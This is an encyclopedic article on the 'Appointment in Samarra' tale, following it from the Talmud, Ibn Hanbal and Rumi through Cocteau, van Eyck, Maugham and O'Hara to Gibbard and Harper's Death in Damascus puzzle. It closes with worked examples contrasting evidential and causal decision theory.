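# Appointment in Samarra: the tale of the servant who fled Death, and the Death in Damascus problem

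## The tale and its oldest versions

"Appointment in Samarra" is the usual English name for an old Middle Eastern tale about a person who flees Death and dies at the place of refuge. Most English readers know W. Somerset Maugham's version, from his 1933 play *Sheppey*. Rabbis in late antiquity told the tale about two scribes at King Solomon's court, and Muslim writers told it about a man whom the wind carried to India. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper based a puzzle about rational choice on it, called Death in Damascus, and decision theorists still disagree about the answer.

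In the best-known version, a merchant in Baghdad sends his servant to the market to buy provisions. The servant comes back pale and shaking. He tells his master that a woman jostled him in the crowd, and that when he turned round he saw she was Death, making a threatening gesture. He borrows the merchant's horse and gallops off to Samarra, a town on the Tigris about 125 kilometres from Baghdad, where he thinks Death will not find him. The merchant then goes to the market, finds Death and asks why she threatened his servant. She answers that she was only surprised to see him in Baghdad, because she had an appointment with him that night in Samarra.

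### Solomon's two scribes

The Babylonian Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law and lore that took shape by about the sixth century, tells the tale in Sukkah 53a, on a page about the nights of rejoicing in the Jerusalem Temple at the autumn festival. Hillel the Elder used to say at these celebrations that his feet took him to the place he loved. The Talmud then quotes a darker saying about feet by Rabbi Yohanan, a third-century teacher, that a person's feet are his guarantors, and "to the place where he is in demand, there they lead him". The Aramaic word for guarantor is the ordinary one for somebody who stands surety for a debt. Rashi, the medieval commentator, took the debt to be death. OU Torah's *Siman* reports his explanation that when a man's time comes, his feet bring him to the spot where he must die.

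A story follows to prove the point. One day Solomon saw that the Angel of Death was sad and asked him why. The angel replied that his superiors were demanding two men who sat at court, Elihoreph and Ahijah, the sons of Shisha, whom the First Book of Kings lists as Solomon's scribes. Solomon handed the two over to the demons in his service and sent them to the district of Luz, where they died on arrival. The next day the angel was happy, and Solomon again asked why. The angel replied that Solomon had sent the scribes to the very place where the angel's orders required them. Solomon himself then spoke the saying about the feet.

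The Aramaic gives no reason for the angel's sadness, but the last exchange shows that his orders named a place as well as two men, and the men were in the wrong place. The English text in Kreuzberg Kollel's *Kollel Commentary on Sukkah 53* adds that the scribes lived in the palace and never went to Luz, so the angel could not complete his mission. This is an editor's gloss, but it is hard to see what else would make the angel miserable on the first day and cheerful on the second. Solomon evidently took the sadness as a sign that the scribes were in danger where they sat, as anyone hearing the story for the first time is likely to do, and by sending them to Luz he removed the one obstacle to their deaths.

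Luz was therefore a fixed appointment, a place of death settled in advance that no one's choices would change. If the order had applied wherever the scribes were, the angel could have taken them in Jerusalem and would have had no reason to be sad.

In the Talmud, the Angel of Death can be delayed or take the wrong person. Sefaria's *Angel of Death (primary)*, a collection of passages in an online library of Jewish texts, includes several such stories. In one, the angel's messenger cannot approach Rav Hisda while the rabbi is studying aloud, so he sits on a cedar at the study house until it cracks, Hisda falls silent and the messenger takes him. In another, King David knows from God that he will die on a Sabbath, and spends every Sabbath studying without a break. The angel shakes the trees behind the house, and when David goes out to investigate the noise, a step gives way beneath him, he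 stops reciting and he dies. In a third, the messenger is sent for a hairdresser named Miriam but fetches a woman of the same name who looks after children. Although it is not yet her time, the angel keeps her because she has already come. The rabbis who told these stories did not all think the time of death was unalterable, which makes the scribes' fixed appointment more striking.

Given what he knew, Solomon had good reason to choose Luz as a refuge. The Book of Judges tells how Israelite scouts met a man coming out of a city they meant to take. They promised him kindness if he showed them the way in, and the Israelites spared him and his family when they killed the other inhabitants. He went to the land of the Hittites and built a new city, which he called Luz. In Sotah 46b, available in Hebrew and English on Sefaria, the rabbis added marvels to the story of this city. They said that Sennacherib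 and Nebuchadnezzar both attacked it and failed, and that the Angel of Death has no permission to pass through it. But when its old people grow weary of life, the others take them outside the wall, where they die.

The immunity was the founder's reward for showing the scouts the entrance, and the rabbis marvelled at how little he had done to earn it, since he had not walked a step. One of them thought he had only twisted his mouth in the right direction. Rabbi Yohanan, who is also the source of the saying about feet, thought he had pointed with a finger.

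Many retellings put the scribes' deaths at the gate of Luz, because the angel may not enter the city. OU Torah has the angel waiting there for them. Miguel Díez, in *El gesto de la muerte* (2009), a Spanish survey of the tale's many versions, translates freely and has them die before they reach the gates. In another English version, which Sefaria quotes, the angel himself tells Solomon that they died "at the gate of Luz". No gate appears in the Aramaic. The scribes die when they reach the *mahoza* of Luz, a word that the English translators render as "district", which doesn't specify the exact spot. The gate is an inference from reading Sukkah and Sotah together: if nobody dies inside the walls, the scribes must have died outside them. The inference is sensible, and "district" leaves room for it.

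The version in the Jerusalem Talmud, which rabbis in Galilee compiled around the year 400, does not mention Luz. It appears in a long discussion of death and burial (Sefaria, *Jerusalem Talmud Kilayim.9.2.32*), which credits the saying about feet to a different rabbi, Hama bar Hanina. The first illustration is King Ahab. In the First Book of Kings, God asks who will entice Ahab to go up and fall at Ramoth-Gilead, and the rabbis ask why he could not have died at home. In the second illustration, Solomon sees the Angel of Death looking at Elihoreph and Ahijah and grinding his teeth, so he speaks a word and puts them "into space", where the angel collects them. The angel comes back laughing and explains that God had told him to take the two men from space, and that he had wondered who would put them there until God gave Solomon the idea.

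In this version the angel states outright what the Babylonian version leaves the listener to work out, and this is the best support for the modern explanation of his sadness. He also says that God used Solomon's wish to save his scribes to bring them to the right place, so it seems the rescue attempt was fixed as well as the place. In the Babylonian version, nobody prompts Solomon to save them.

A third case comes next in the same passage. Rabbi Judah the Patriarch, who led the Jewish community in Palestine around the year 200, sees the angel grinding his teeth at two of Judah's students. Judah sends them to the South, hoping that exile will atone for their sins, but the angel takes their lives there. Storytellers could evidently fit the tale to new people even in this early period.

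Díez reports that the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel considered Sukkah 53a, in the Babylonian Talmud, the original of the tale, or at least its oldest known form. The Jerusalem Talmud has the better claim by date because it was compiled earlier. But both works preserve stories older than themselves, so their dates of compilation do not settle which telling came first.

### The stare and the wind

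An early written form of the Islamic version appears in the *Zuhd* ("Renunciation"), a collection of reports about piety and detachment from the world by the Baghdad scholar Ahmad ibn Hanbal, who died in 855. It is number 222 on Hadith Unlocked, a site that publishes such reports in Arabic and English. In the story, the Angel of Death visited Solomon and stared at one of the men sitting with him. After the angel left, the man asked who the visitor was, and Solomon told him. The man said the angel had looked at him as if he wanted him. Solomon asked what he would like to do, and the man asked for the wind to carry him to India. Solomon, whom the wind obeys in the Quran, had it take him there. When the angel next came, Solomon asked why he had stared at the man. The angel answered, "I was amazed by him", because he had been ordered to take the man's soul in India but had found him sitting with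 Solomon.

Muslim scholars began each report with a chain of the people who had passed it on. Ibn Hanbal's son got this story from his father, who got it from Abdallah ibn Numayr, who got it from al-A'mash. At that point the Arabic seems to divide into two lines, one to a man called Khaythama and one through Hamza to Shahr ibn Hawshab, though the English heading on Hadith Unlocked combines them into one. Neither line reaches Muhammad, so the report has no standing as a saying of the Prophet. It is a story that pious Muslims told in the generations after him. Shahr died in the early eighth century, so if the chain is sound, Muslims were already telling the tale by then. Even if the chain is unsound, Ibn Hanbal's book shows that the tale existed in the ninth century.

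The Muslim version closely resembles the one in the Jerusalem Talmud. In both, Solomon is the host, the angel's look sets events in motion, and the angel later explains that his orders named a place and that he was puzzled about how the victim would get there. A shared stock of Solomon stories would explain the resemblance, though the resemblance alone cannot show how the tale travelled. The Muslim tellers changed who makes the mistake. In the Talmud, the king misjudges the danger and the scribes have no say, whereas in the Muslim version the man who will die misreads the angel's face and asks to go to the country where the angel is to meet him.

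Four centuries later the same story appears under the name of Baydawi, a Persian scholar of the late thirteenth century whose commentary on the Quran became a standard work. The angel again stares at a friend of Solomon's, the friend asks to be carried to India by the wind, and the angel explains that he was surprised to find the man in Canaan. Díez takes this text from a modern Mexican anthology, Edmundo Valadés's *El libro de la imaginación*, and cites no passage in the commentary. The story would fit best under Quran 31:34, which says that no soul knows in what land it will die, but the anthology's text is no evidence that Baydawi told it there. He certainly did not invent it, since the plot and much of the phrasing match Ibn Hanbal's report, which Díez leaves out of his list of early versions.

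### Rumi's argument against exertion

Rumi, the Persian poet and mystic who died in 1273, retold the story far more vividly in the first book of his *Masnavi*, from line 956. A nobleman runs into Solomon's hall of justice one morning with a pale face and blue lips. Azrael, the Angel of Death, has given him a look "full of wrath and hate", and he begs the king to have the wind take him to India, where he might save his life. The wind carries him over the water to the farthest part of India. The next day Solomon asks Azrael whether he glared at the man to drive him from his home. Azrael says he was not angry. He had looked at the man in astonishment, because God had ordered him to take the man's life in India and he could not see how the man would get there without wings.

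In his heading, Rumi says that trust in God is superior to exertion and that exertion is of little use. He interrupts the story to apply this lesson. People run away from poverty, he writes, and so fall into the jaws of greed. He compares the fear of poverty to the nobleman's terror, and greed and striving to India. The nobleman runs to India for safety and dies there, and in the same way someone who fears poverty takes refuge in greed, which does him the harm he was trying to avoid.

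In the poem, the tale is also part of a debate between a lion and the animals he hunts. The animals want him to stop hunting and accept a daily ration, so they argue for trust in God and offer the story of the nobleman as one of their proofs. Rumi sides with the animals in his heading, but he lets the lion, who is not persuaded, answer with the exertions of prophets and believers. The lion has a point, because one flight that ended badly cannot show that all effort is useless. The nobleman's effort failed because he misread a look and chose the wrong country. The animals' conclusion follows only if every other effort against God's decree would also fail, which is what the two sides are arguing about.

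| Version | Who flees | Who helps | What the angel feels | Where death falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem Talmud | Two scribes, whom Solomon sends | Solomon, with a word | Grinds his teeth, then laughs | "Space" |
| Babylonian Talmud | The same two scribes | Solomon and his demons | Sadness, then joy | The district of Luz |
| Ibn Hanbal and Baydawi | A man at Solomon's court, at his own request | Solomon and the wind | Amazement | India |
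| Rumi | A frightened nobleman, at his own request | Solomon and the wind | Astonishment, which the man takes for anger | The farthest part of India |
| Maugham | A merchant's servant, at his own request | The merchant, with a horse | Surprise, which the servant takes for a threat | Samarra |

### Two doubtful pedigrees

Accounts of the tale's history often include another ninth-century version, attributed to Fudayl ibn Ayad, an early Muslim ascetic. In it, a Sufi's disciple at an inn in Baghdad overhears the Angel of Death telling a companion that he has several calls to make in the city over the next three weeks. The disciple hires the fastest horse he can find and rides day and night to Samarkand. Death meets the Sufi master and asks about the disciple. The master says he must be somewhere in Baghdad, perhaps in an inn. Death replies that this is odd, because the list has the disciple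 down for collection in Samarkand in four weeks' time.

Díez places this second in his chronological order, after the Talmud, and names Fudayl's book as *Hikayat-i-Naqshia*. His only reference for it is a Spanish translation of *Tales of the Dervishes*, a 1967 book by Idris Shah, a popular writer on Sufism. More than eleven centuries separate the supposed author from Shah's book. The title is also suspicious because it is in Persian, and the oldest surviving prose books in the Persian of the Islamic period date from the tenth century, well after Fudayl's death. The story, with its Baghdad setting, fast horse and ordinary master in place of Solomon, looks much more like the twentieth-century tellings than like anything in Ibn Hanbal. An older manuscript could still turn up to support Shah's attribution, but until one does, the safe date for this version is 1967, and the ninth-century Muslim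 text to cite is Ibn Hanbal's.

The other claim is that the tale comes from the *Thousand and One Nights*. Díez prints an example of the versions attributed to the collection, in which a caliph's servant called Abdul meets a tall man in black at the Baghdad market and flees to his father's house in Samarra. He reports that no known edition of the *Nights* contains the story. This is not conclusive, because the collection exists in many differing editions and he does not list the ones he consulted. Identifying the night on which the story is told would be enough to refute him, but the Abdul version gives no night number.

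The *Nights* do have a tale similar in spirit. On Night 463 a beggarly stranger walks unannounced into the palace of a tyrannical king of Israel and reveals himself as the Angel of Death. The king pleads for a day to repent and return the wealth he has taken, and then for an hour. The angel refuses both, because the king's days, hours and breaths are numbered and only one breath remains. He takes the king's soul, and the king falls dead from his throne. Unlike the servant in the Samarra tale, the king never tries to flee, and the angel finds him where he is meant to die.

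## How the tale reached Maugham and O'Hara

Henry Wadsworth Longfellow put the Islamic version into English verse in "Azrael", a short poem in the third part of his *Tales of a Wayside Inn* (1873). Travellers at a Massachusetts inn take turns telling stories, and a Spanish Jew tells this one. Solomon is walking outside his palace with an Indian rajah, Runjeet-Sing, who notices a white figure studying his face. Solomon tells him that it is Azrael, the Angel of Death. The rajah begs Solomon to have the wind carry him to India, and Solomon raises his ring and sends him there. Azrael then says with a smile that Solomon did well to agree, because he himself was on his way to India to look for the rajah.

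Solomon, the stare and the wind are all in Ibn Hanbal's report. Longfellow changed the story by making the frightened man an Indian rajah, who therefore asks for refuge in his own country. In older versions, the angel could not see how a man at Solomon's court would get to India in time, but Longfellow's Azrael is going where anyone would expect to find a rajah. Azrael is not certain whom he has been staring at. Unlike the older angels, he mentions no orders, and he might have taken the rajah at the palace gate once he recognized him.

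### From a stare to a gesture

Fifty years later the tale appeared in Paris without Solomon. The poet Jean Cocteau placed it at the start of the second chapter of *Le Grand Écart* (1923), a novel about a Parisian student, and told it in about ninety words. A young Persian gardener tells his prince that he met Death that morning and that she made a threatening gesture. He wishes that by some miracle he could be in Isfahan by evening. The prince lends him his horses. That afternoon the prince meets Death and asks about the gesture. She replies that it was one of surprise, because she had seen the gardener far from Isfahan that morning and must take him in Isfahan that evening.

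The prince repeats the gardener's phrase, *geste de menace*, and Death changes only the last word in reply. Cocteau also set the whole story in a single day and had horses carry the gardener instead of the wind, though the gardener's wish for a miracle may be a remnant of the older plot.

Just before the tale, Cocteau compares life to a folded map that shows only one small new road at a time, and adds that we think we choose but have no choice. The tale supports only part of this. Nobody makes the gardener pick Isfahan, and although his choice turns out badly, the tale doesn't show that he could not have chosen differently.

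Cocteau had known the story for years. The American novelist Edith Wharton, who lived in Paris, recalled in *A Backward Glance* (1934) that she met him at a painter's country house near Dieppe when he was nineteen or twenty, around 1909. Of all his sayings, she remembered only one story, which he said he had read somewhere. She never managed to trace it. In the story, a sultan's favourite runs to his master in Damascus because Death has stretched out his arms at him in the palace garden. He borrows the sultan's swiftest horse and sets off for Baghdad. Death explains to the angry sultan that he only threw up his arms in surprise, because he has a tryst with the youth that night in Baghdad.

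Wharton was writing more than twenty years after the event. In Black Gate's *Edith Wharton, Jean Cocteau, and an Ancient Mesopotamian Tale*, Rich Horton wonders whether she had seen O'Hara's novel, which came out in the same year. This seems unlikely, because the garden, the raised arms and the flight from Damascus are not in O'Hara's epigraph, and a reader who had just met the story there would hardly write that she could not trace it. If she remembered correctly, the misread gesture goes back to something Cocteau read before the First World War.

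### The Dutch gardener

In 1926 the Dutch poet Pieter Nicolaas van Eyck published "De tuinman en de dood" ("The Gardener and Death"), sixteen lines in rhyming couplets. In the text of his collected works (1958), a Persian nobleman tells the story. His gardener rushes in, white with fright, and says that he was pruning in the rose garden when he looked behind him and saw Death. As the gardener hurried away, Death made a threatening gesture with his hand. The gardener asks for a horse so that he can reach Isfahan before evening. That afternoon the nobleman meets Death waiting silently in the cedar park and asks about the threat. Death smiles and says he was surprised to see the gardener quietly at work there that morning, because he had to fetch him in Isfahan that evening.

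Dutch children learn van Eyck's poem by heart at school, according to Díez. On 10 June 1995 the writer Herman Franke, in the newspaper *Trouw*, accused van Eyck of blatant plagiarism for publishing the old tale, almost unchanged, as his own. Díez, who knows the article through another writer, Raúl Rossetti, reports that it caused a great stir.

The gardener, the Persian setting, Isfahan and the misread gesture are in Cocteau's version and in none of the medieval ones, so van Eyck very probably worked from *Le Grand Écart* or from whatever Cocteau had read. The charge that he passed the story off as his own is weaker. A year after the poem appeared in an almanac, the poet Martinus Nijhoff called it van Eyck's best poem and mentioned in passing that it was, "as is known", a verse adaptation of a Persian legend. His piece is now on DBNL, a digital library of Dutch literature. Dutch readers of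 poetry evidently knew that van Eyck had not invented the plot, though they may not have known how many of the details were already in Cocteau's three-year-old novel.

### Death's speech in *Sheppey*

Maugham wrote *Sheppey*, his last play, in 1932, and it opened at Wyndham's Theatre in London on 14 September 1933. Its hero is Joseph Miller, a hairdresser nicknamed Sheppey after his birthplace, the Isle of Sheppey in Kent. He wins £8,500 in the Irish lottery and, after reading the Bible, decides to spend it on charity. His family, who have plans for the money, find a psychiatrist who agrees that he is mad. At the end of the third act, Death comes for him. Sheppey tells her he wishes he had gone to the Isle of Sheppey when the doctor advised it, because she would not have thought of looking for him there. She replies by telling him the tale.

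Sheppey believes he would have lived if he had gone to the island in Kent. His regret rests on this counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if he had acted differently. The tale Death tells in reply does not refute it. The servant dies because his appointment is in Samarra and he rides there. If Sheppey's appointment was likewise fixed at his home, going to the island would have saved him. Death's answer works only if she would have met him on the island, and nothing in her story shows that she would.

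In the older versions, somebody else narrates and the angel speaks only to explain himself. Maugham made Death the narrator of the whole story. She first appears as a woman the servant describes to his master, and calls herself "me" only when the merchant finds her in the market. She evidently knows a good deal, since she can repeat what the two men said at home, yet she was astonished to see the servant. On stage, she tells the story to a man she has come to collect.

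Death is feminine in Cocteau's French because the noun *mort* is feminine. English nouns have no such gender, so Maugham could have made Death a man, as van Eyck did. His choice of a woman makes the encounter more ordinary. In Rumi's version an angel looks angrily at the nobleman, whereas in Maugham's a woman bumps into the servant in a crowd, and he recognises her as Death only when he turns round.

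Maugham also changed what Death has to do. The medieval angels had orders from God, and Cocteau's Death "must" take the gardener. Maugham's Death has an appointment, a word that implies two people agreed to meet, but the servant knows nothing of it and she doesn't mention who made it. Her speech ends with "Samarra", the city where the servant has chosen to hide. Maugham leaves out the death itself, and the audience infers it from the repeated name. Van Eyck had already ended with the name of the city, but Maugham's city is also close enough to Baghdad that a strong horse might reach it by night, so the servant needs neither Solomon's wind nor a miracle.

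### Maugham's source

O'Hara wrote in a later foreword to his novel that Maugham would be the first to admit that he had not invented the story, and that the legend was thousands of years old. The version set in Baghdad and Samarra cannot be that old, because the caliph al-Mansur founded Baghdad in 762 and Samarra became a capital only in 836.

The historian Ralph Luker, in Cliopatria's *Eu -- bloody -- reka!* (2006), suggests that Maugham may have worked from an English translation of "When Death Came to Baghdad", the text credited to Fudayl ibn Ayad. Luker was annotating a 1965 sermon by the American preacher Vernon Johns, in which the servant flees to Samarkand, and he says he has yet to check his references in a library. The website Creature and Creator says Maugham "probably" used such a translation. Neither source names a translator or a date. The earliest secure date for the text is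 still 1967, when Idris Shah's book was published, two years after Maugham died.

Even if an earlier translation turned up, it would be a poor match. The table sets the "Fudayl" text beside the other modern versions.

| Version | Who flees | What alarms him | Means of escape | Where and when Death expects him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocteau, as Wharton remembered him | A sultan's favourite | Death stretches out his arms | The sultan's swiftest horse | Baghdad, that night |
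| Cocteau, 1923 | A prince's gardener | A threatening gesture | The prince's horses | Isfahan, that evening |
| Van Eyck, 1926 | A nobleman's gardener | A threatening hand | The nobleman's horse | Isfahan, that evening |
| Maugham, 1933 | A merchant's servant | A jostle and a threatening gesture | The merchant's horse | Samarra, that night |
| "Fudayl", in Shah, 1967 | A Sufi's disciple | He overhears Death's plans | A hired horse | Samarkand, in four weeks |

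The "Fudayl" text lacks the gesture, the loan of a horse and the master who demands an explanation, which make up most of Maugham's plot. Its Samarkand also looks late. The earliest dated version with that city that Díez and Luker list is Jacques Deval's 1950s play *Ce soir à Samarcande*. In the passage Díez prints, a woman bumps into a vizier in a crowd, and he turns round to find that she is Death. This is so close to *Sheppey* that Deval surely took it from there and changed the town.

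Cocteau is a much better candidate. His version has the threat, the loan, the master's question, the correction and the deadline, in the same order as Maugham's. Maugham could easily have read it, since he grew up in Paris speaking French and was living on the French Riviera when he wrote the play.

Still, the likeness does not prove that Maugham borrowed from *Le Grand Écart*. His servant comes home white and sees Death when he turns round. Cocteau's novel lacks both details, but they appear in van Eyck's poem, which nobody supposes Maugham had read. Maugham and van Eyck could each have invented them, or both could have known a fuller version of the story. Wharton's memoir makes a fuller version more plausible, because Cocteau told her that he had found the story in print. English readers could also find Rumi's version, which includes the pale face, in James Redhouse's translation of 1881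 or Reynold Nicholson's of 1926, though in Rumi Death looks at the man instead of gesturing, and the man escapes on the wind instead of a horse. Maugham most likely drew on Cocteau's novel or a lost version related to it, and a letter or notebook entry would be needed to decide between them.

### O'Hara's title

The speech became much better known than the play, thanks to John O'Hara, an American journalist and short-story writer. He began his first novel in December 1933, at the age of twenty-eight, and finished it in under four months, as Charles McGrath recounts in an introduction to the book. Wolff (2003), in *The Road to Samarra*, describes how the title came about. The writer Dorothy Parker had been reading the manuscript, and over tea at her apartment she showed O'Hara the passage in *Sheppey* as a possible epigraph. He announced that it was his title, but she disagreed. His publisher,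 Alfred Harcourt, hated the title and proposed *Swell Guy*. O'Hara kept his choice, and *Appointment in Samarra* came out in August 1934, with Death's speech at the front.

The novel follows Julian English, a well-off car dealer in a Pennsylvania town. He throws a drink in the face of an investor in his business, goes out to a car with a gangster's girlfriend and brawls at his club. Then he kills himself with exhaust fumes in his garage. In the foreword, which Díez quotes in Spanish, O'Hara says he did not base the novel on the legend. He says that Maugham had told it gracefully and that this telling suited the inevitability of Julian's death.

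Sinclair Lewis called O'Hara's title "atrocious philosophy", but Wolff defends it as fittingly deterministic. A contributor to the John O'Hara Society's *Some Thoughts on Appointment in Samarra and Julian English* (2013) could never connect the speech with Julian's death, and suspected O'Hara of trying to be somebody he was not.

The doubter has a point, since Julian is not running away from death, misreads no gesture, and dies at home. If his end is inevitable, the cause is his character, whereas nothing about the servant's character explains why Death expects him in Samarra. The epigraph matters more for its effect on the reader. As McGrath notes, it establishes from the first page that the book will end in a death, so the reader follows Julian knowing something he doesn't, much as Death watched the servant in the market.

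### Later versions

Jorge Luis Borges, Silvina Ocampo and Adolfo Bioy Casares included Cocteau's text in their *Antología de la literatura fantástica* (1940), and it became the best-known version in Spanish. In Peter Bogdanovich's film *Targets* (1968), Boris Karloff recites Maugham's version almost word for word.

Two Spanish writers, both reprinted by Díez, changed the outcome. In a 1981 fable by Juan Benet, a servant reports that Death has been asking for his master, a merchant. The merchant thinks Death dislikes fixed dates, so he invites her to call, expecting this to keep her away. She accepts and comes on a friendly visit. The servant panics at the door and suspects a plot against himself. He stabs the merchant and runs, and Death is surprised to find a corpse.

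The Basque novelist Bernardo Atxaga retold the story in *Obabakoak* (1988) and then wrote a second version in which the servant survives, even though he flees to Isfahan, the city where Death meant to take him. He goes from door to door there asking for shelter until a mirror maker, Kalbum Dahabin, takes him in. Dahabin explains that, by law, Death can never take the servant if she fails to do so by sunrise, and hides him in his shop. Death bursts in at dawn, sees ten identical servants, seizes one and hurries out into the daylight, but she has taken only a mirror.

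## Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus

Nobody in the tale asks whether the servant would have lived if he had stayed in Baghdad. The answer depends on how Death came to have an appointment in Samarra, which Maugham doesn't explain.

If the appointment was fixed, Death was going to be in Samarra whatever the servant did, so he would have lived through at least that night if he had stayed at home. Death might have made a new appointment for the next day, but nothing in her speech suggests it. The servant's mistake was a false belief about where she would be. Given that belief, it made sense to ride off, just as it made sense for Solomon to send his scribes away from a sad angel. If the servant had known she would be in Samarra, the decision to stay at home would have been easy.

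Now suppose Death had written down Samarra because she forecast that the servant would go there. This would be a predicted appointment, one based on a reliable forecast of where the person will be, and knowing about it would help the servant much less. If he had been going to stay in Baghdad, Death would probably have written down Baghdad, so he should expect to meet her in whichever city he picks. Yet once she had written down Samarra, staying in Baghdad would have saved him, because nothing he did that afternoon could change what she had written earlier.

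Neither kind of appointment amounts to fatalism, the view that what people do makes no difference to what happens to them. In a fatalist version, Death would take the servant that night wherever he was, and she would have no reason to be astonished to see him in Baghdad. With a fixed or a predicted appointment, he dies only because he is in the city where Death expects him, so where he goes makes a difference. Even in the Jerusalem Talmud, where God gives Solomon the idea of moving the scribes, they die because he moves them.

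### From Samarra to Aleppo

Gibbard and Harper published their version in a volume of conference proceedings in 1978. Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, recalls that the paper began at a conference in the spring of 1975, when Gibbard was staying at his house. Harper came home one evening and told Gibbard about a dispute over the probability of "if" sentences, and their long discussion led to a draft for a joint talk. He says Gibbard deserves far more of the credit for the paper and calls the case "Gibbard's Death in Damascus".

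In Gibbard and Harper's story, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then recovers "his ghastly composure" and says that he is coming for him tomorrow. The terrified man buys a camel that night and rides to Aleppo. The next day Death knocks at the door of the room where he is hiding. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see the man there because he knew he was to find him in Aleppo the next day.

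Gibbard and Harper's version leaves out the master who lent the horse, so the victim hears Death's explanation himself. Death also tells the man he is coming for him, whereas Maugham's servant had only a gesture to go on. The announcement is true, but the man takes it to mean that Death will come for him in Damascus.

In a footnote, Gibbard and Harper cite the speech from *Sheppey* that faces the opening of O'Hara's novel, and add that the story is undoubtedly much older. They thus seem to have met the tale as O'Hara's epigraph. The footnote lists O'Hara's 1934 publisher as Random House instead of Harcourt, and does not explain the change of cities. Wharton's sultan also lived in Damascus, but there is no sign that either philosopher had read her memoir.

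Gibbard and Harper may have added the case late. According to *Death in Damascus*, a web page that reprints the passage and the footnote, the freely available draft of the paper does not discuss the case. The page does not identify the draft, but it is probably *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which Gibbard and Harper circulated in January 1976 as a discussion paper at Northwestern University. If so, they added the case in the following two years.

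### The appointment book

The story of the camel could still be about a fixed appointment. In the next paragraph, Gibbard and Harper turn it into a decision problem by supposing that the man knows how Death's appointments work. Death works from an appointment book that gives a time and a place. A person dies if and only if the book correctly lists the city he will be in at that time. The entries go into the book weeks ahead, based on highly reliable predictions, and the man has an entry for the next day. He would therefore take his being in either Damascus or Aleppo as strong evidence that the book lists that city.

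The problem requires that the man die if he is in the city named in the book and survive if he is anywhere else, a rule the tale only implies. If Death could also kill him in a city the book did not name, the man would gain nothing by avoiding the named one. If he could survive in the named city, he would have to consider how to defend himself there as well as where to go.

Gibbard and Harper added the predictions to the story. Without them, the man's choice would give him no evidence about what is in the book, and he could go to whichever city he thought was less likely to be listed there.

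It also matters that the entry is weeks old. Suppose Death waited to see which road the man took and only then wrote down the city. Death would follow him to Aleppo or find him in Damascus, so the man might as well stay and save the cost of the trip. With an old entry, his choice is evidence of which city is written in the book but has no effect on it. Decision theorists disagree about what to do in this situation.

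Finally, Maugham's servant and the man who buys the camel both act on a misunderstanding. Their deaths are unlucky, but they raise no puzzle about rational choice, because better information would have saved them. The man in the decision problem, by contrast, knows how Death makes appointments and has no false beliefs to correct. He is missing only the name in the book, which he can't find out in time.

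### Two kinds of expected utility

Decision theorists usually rate an act by its expected utility. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The title of Gibbard and Harper's paper refers to a disagreement about which probabilities to use.

According to evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. It uses conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each outcome given that the person does the act. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, writes the formula as

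V(A) = Σ prob(S | A) × D(S)

where A is the act, S stands for each possible outcome in turn, and D(S) is how desirable that outcome is. According to causal decision theory, one should choose the act whose expected effects are best. Gibbard and Harper's formula for it is

U(A) = Σ prob(A □→ S) × D(S)

The box and arrow stand for a counterfactual, so "A □→ S" means "if I were to do A, S would happen". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter that the probabilities of such sentences be used, and Gibbard and Harper developed and published the idea. They called V the value of an act and U its utility, and argued that U is the right guide to action.

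The two formulas differ only in the probability they use, a difference also found in ordinary English. Harper illustrates it with a well-known pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Almost everyone accepts that if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did, because we know Kennedy was shot. Far fewer people accept that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have, because that would require something like a second gunman in reserve.

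The man in Damascus can form a similar pair of sentences. "If I am in Aleppo tomorrow, the book lists Aleppo" is almost certain, because the predictions are reliable. "If I were to go to Aleppo, the book would list Aleppo" is only as likely as the book already listing Aleppo, because his journey cannot change the entry. V uses the probability that goes with the first sentence, and U uses the probability of the second.

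The standard example of a conflict between the theories is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains $1 million, while causal decision theorists take both, because the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone whatever the predictor did.

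In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whichever prediction was made. The man in Damascus has no such option, since going to Aleppo is better if the book lists Damascus and staying is better if it lists Aleppo. A causal decision theorist therefore has to ask how likely each entry is.

### A worked example

Gibbard and Harper's two cities are equally attractive apart from Death. Later writers often make the journey slightly costly. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, cites a 1984 paper by Reed Richter for this variation. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets the value of survival at 10 and the cost of the journey at 1, which gives these payoffs:

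| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | -1 |

Let q be the probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Staying yields 10 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 10q. Fleeing yields 9 with probability 1 - q and -1 with probability q, so it is worth 9 - 10q. A causal decision theorist uses the same q for both acts because the man's choice does not affect the entry.

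But q depends on what the man expects himself to do. Suppose the predictions are right 99% of the time. If he is sure he will stay, he should think there is only a 1% chance that Death will be in Aleppo, and if he is sure he will flee, he should put it at 99%.

| What the man is sure he will do | q | Worth of staying | Worth of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Flee | 0.99 | 9.9 | -0.9 |

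A causal decision theorist compares the two acts within a row, given what the man believes at the time. Fleeing looks far better when he is sure he will stay, at 8.9 against 0.1, and staying looks far better when he is sure he will flee, at 9.9 against -0.9.

An evidential decision theorist asks how good the news of each act would be, and compares staying in the upper row with fleeing in the lower row. Staying is better, at 0.1 against -0.9. The man almost certainly dies either way, but by staying he avoids the journey. If he didn't mind the journey, the two acts would be equally good news and the evidential theory would favour neither.

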